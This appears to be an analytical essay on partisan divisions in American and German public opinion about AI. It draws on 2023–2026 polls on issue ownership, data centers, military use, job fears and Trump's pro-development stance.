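Party differences in surveys are weaker evidence than experiments that people take cues from their party. In *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) asked 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans in March 2024 how much accuracy, safety, reducing bias and promoting positive social values mattered to them when choosing an AI service. Supporters of the Democrats and of the German Greens rated all four as more important than other people did. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch consider this consistent with party cues, since both parties' leaders have argued for moderating online content.

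Two of their results fit that explanation poorly. Democrats also cared more than Republicans about accuracy, which Republican leaders haven't opposed. The party difference on reducing bias was larger in Germany than in the United States, although American parties have fought more than German ones over content moderation. Democrats and Greens may have wanted fairer software before any politician mentioned it.

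No published experiment seems to have told people that their own party's leaders want AI slowed down or sped up and then measured how worried they were about AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) offers a possible template. It randomly assigned people to read about deceptive uses of AI by either Democratic or Republican candidates, to test whether they would discount bad news about their own side.

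### Which party voters trust on AI

Political scientists say a party "owns" an issue when voters consistently think it would handle that issue better. Pollsters asked about AI four times in the weeks before the 2026 midterm elections. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports the New York Times/Siena figures, and *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports the Quinnipiac figures.

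| Poll | Date | Democrats better | Republicans better | Chose neither side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena | released September 15 | 40% | 42% | 18% |
| AP-NORC | September 24–28 | 23% | 21% | 56% |
| Quinnipiac | released September 29 | 42% | 29% | 29% |
| Navigator | October 1–5 | 32% | 23% | 44% |

Republicans led on AI in the Times/Siena poll by a margin within the margin of error, but they led on no other issue. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac found a 13-point Democratic lead on AI. Much of the difference probably comes from how the questions were asked. Labow reports that 39% told AP-NORC that neither party could be trusted to do a good job. Quinnipiac counted "no difference" only when voters volunteered it, and 13% did. People who have to choose may name the party they usually prefer.

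Voters are unusually undecided about AI. In the Navigator survey, only 20% trusted neither party on immigration or were unsure, and 26% on jobs and the economy. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked in early 2026 whether Kamala Harris would have done better or worse than Trump on eight issues. About 24% said "about the same" on AI regulation, the most for any issue. Even so, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said Harris would have done better on AI regulation, a 65-point gap that was the smallest of the eight.

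Neither party owns AI as an issue, but that probably isn't why public opinion has been slow to divide. In the AP-NORC poll, Democrats and Republicans were 22 points apart on whether AI is developing too fast, even though more people distrusted both parties than trusted either one. A Democrat can think her party's leaders have no plan for AI and still share most Democrats' opinions about it. Ownership matters more for what politicians do next. Both parties have a reason to compete for an issue that neither owns, and a party that expects to win on AI will talk about it more, which would give voters the cues they have lacked.

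### One word for many disputes

When asked about "AI", one person may think of weapons, another of electricity bills and a third of homework. Some of these subjects divide the parties sharply. In March 2026, after the AI company Anthropic argued publicly with the Pentagon over military uses of Anthropic's tools, YouGov (2026) asked whether AI companies should be able to restrict what the military does with their tools. Democrats favored letting companies set restrictions, by 64% to 10%, while Republicans favored letting the military use the tools any way it wants, by 47% to 24%.

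Other subjects divide the parties less. In September, Republicans opposed an AI data center in their own community by 52% to 18%, according to UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026). Even the strongest supporters of Trump's MAGA movement were opposed, by 42% to 25%. Environmental harm usually splits the parties, but EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI* found a smaller party gap for AI (13 points) than for any other industry in its poll. People can object to a data center's noise or its effect on their electricity bills whether or not they care about the climate.

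The two sides can also use the same word for opposite complaints. DiGiuseppe and Robison note that Trump has attacked "woke" AI, while prominent Democrats have warned that AI repeats human prejudice. Both complaints are about bias, so the parties would appear to agree in a survey with questions only about "bias".

Bundling therefore helps to explain why general questions produced small gaps between the parties. But Democrats were more likely than Republicans to expect harm in all 13 areas of life that Annenberg asked about, so none of these gaps offset the others. The gap on AI's overall impact was also close to the smallest of the 13, so people evidently don't form an overall opinion by averaging their opinions on each subject. By 2026, some AI issues divided the parties more than others, but the same party was usually more worried.

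### The case for dormant divisions

Some researchers think the divisions already existed, but that no politician had yet used them. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, by Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and colleagues, uses a November 2023 YouGov survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians. It appeared in *Public Opinion Quarterly* under a slightly longer title, and PsyPost's July 2026 report of a looming partisan battle was based on it.

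The survey asked what people thought AI would do to the economy, including whether it would assist workers or replace them, whether it would raise or lower wages and prices, and whether companies would hire more or fewer people. Latent class analysis produced four groups. Magistro (2026), in *Mapping the Mindsets*, names them:

- Complementers think AI will make workers more capable.
- Substituters think it will replace them.
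- Skeptics doubt that it will do what its promoters promise.
- Uncertains don't know what to expect.

Substituters were more likely to support AI regulation, taxes on automation and limits on immigration. People who saw AI as a threat preferred policies that delay job losses over policies that help workers adapt, such as retraining. These beliefs were also associated with how people voted. Borwein and colleagues conclude that politicians could easily exploit the divisions. Many voters already believe that AI takes jobs, so a candidate could simply blame an opponent for letting it happen.

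The survey shows that beliefs, policy preferences and votes were linked in one month of 2023, but not that a politician can turn them into a movement. Some evidence suggests that this is hard. Battiston and colleagues cite work by Borwein and others in which promises to protect workers won less support when the threat was automation or AI than when it was offshoring. The economic beliefs in the survey may also reveal little about people's views on catastrophic risk, since a person can expect AI to raise wages and still fear that humans will lose control of it.

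The direction of the divide has also changed. *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, by Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, used the same 2023 survey and found signs of an emerging partisan divide, with Democrats more favorable to AI. By autumn 2026, Democrats were the more worried party. The parties switched sides in three years, so events and leaders, rather than old loyalties, seem to have decided which one became more worried.

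### Trump's stance and the gaps of autumn 2026

A lack of clear cues fits the timing best of the four explanations. The Washington Times noted that the parties' opinions of AI companies split after an administration that favored rapid AI development took office. By mid-September 2026, according to Rothschild, Trump was attacking "doomers" and pressing for AI development at full speed. Later that month, the parties were far apart on the pace of AI and the seriousness of its risks.

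Views on the pace of AI development seem to have changed mostly among Republicans. In May 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans thought AI development was moving too fast. In AP-NORC's September poll, the shares were 76% and 54%, so the gap grew from 9 points to 22. The two pollsters used different samples and wording, which may explain part of the change, but these differences would have to affect Republicans much more than Democrats to explain all of it.

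Navigator's results also suggest that Republicans became more favorable toward AI. The share with a favorable view minus the share with an unfavorable one rose from −1 in September to +15 in October, a few weeks after Trump hosted technology executives at an AI summit. But the summit may not explain the whole rise. Republicans had been at +17 in December 2025, so they mostly returned to an earlier position. The score for all Americans rose by 10 points, and Republicans could have produced that rise alone only if they made up more than 60% of the sample. If each survey included about 400 Republicans, chance alone could shift their score by up to 13 points. And 59% of Americans had heard little or nothing about the summit and the executive order Trump signed there.

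Many Republicans didn't know what the president's position was. In the mid-September poll *Trump and AI*, 42% of them were unsure whether they approved of Trump's handling of AI policy. Only 42% thought that Trump put innovation ahead of safety, compared with 63% of Democrats. Democrats may therefore have had a clearer sense of the president's position, which they could then oppose. Republicans also didn't always follow the president on specific questions. In June, Trump issued an order asking AI developers to cooperate voluntarily. A few weeks later, 64% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats supported a formal government review of the most advanced models before release, according to Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*.

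Reaction to Trump can't explain the whole trend in how concerned each party is about AI. In Pew Research Center's surveys, most of the rise in Democrats' concern came between 2021 and 2023, while Biden was president, and it brought them closer to Republicans. The most likely explanation is that ChatGPT and later AI systems worried many Democrats, and that Trump's enthusiasm for AI then made many Republicans less worried than they would otherwise have been.

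### Telling a lasting division from a passing one

If the gaps between the parties mainly reflect opinions of Trump, they should shrink or reverse when someone else is president, as the gap in confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI did after Trump replaced Biden. They should also be wider on current policy than on questions no politician has answered, such as whether a machine should ever be allowed to refuse an order to shut down. If the division is lasting, it should persist under a new president and spread to those unanswered questions and to voters who rarely follow politics. People's opinions on AI should also become easier to predict from their opinions on taxes or the climate.

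A lasting division should also be stable from month to month. Republicans' net view of AI went from +17 to −1 and back to +15 within ten months, which suggests many had not yet made up their minds.

A party gap on AI risk can widen because Republicans become less worried or because worried Republicans leave the party. Only the first would show that party changes opinions on AI. Polls that question different people each time can't distinguish the two, but surveys that question the same people repeatedly could. Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans’ Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace* describes a new project by Magistro that will survey 2,000 people in each of four waves over 18 months. It will show how quickly beliefs about AI and jobs change. But Magistro announced it in June 2026 as a two-year project, so it should end before the next president takes office in January 2029.
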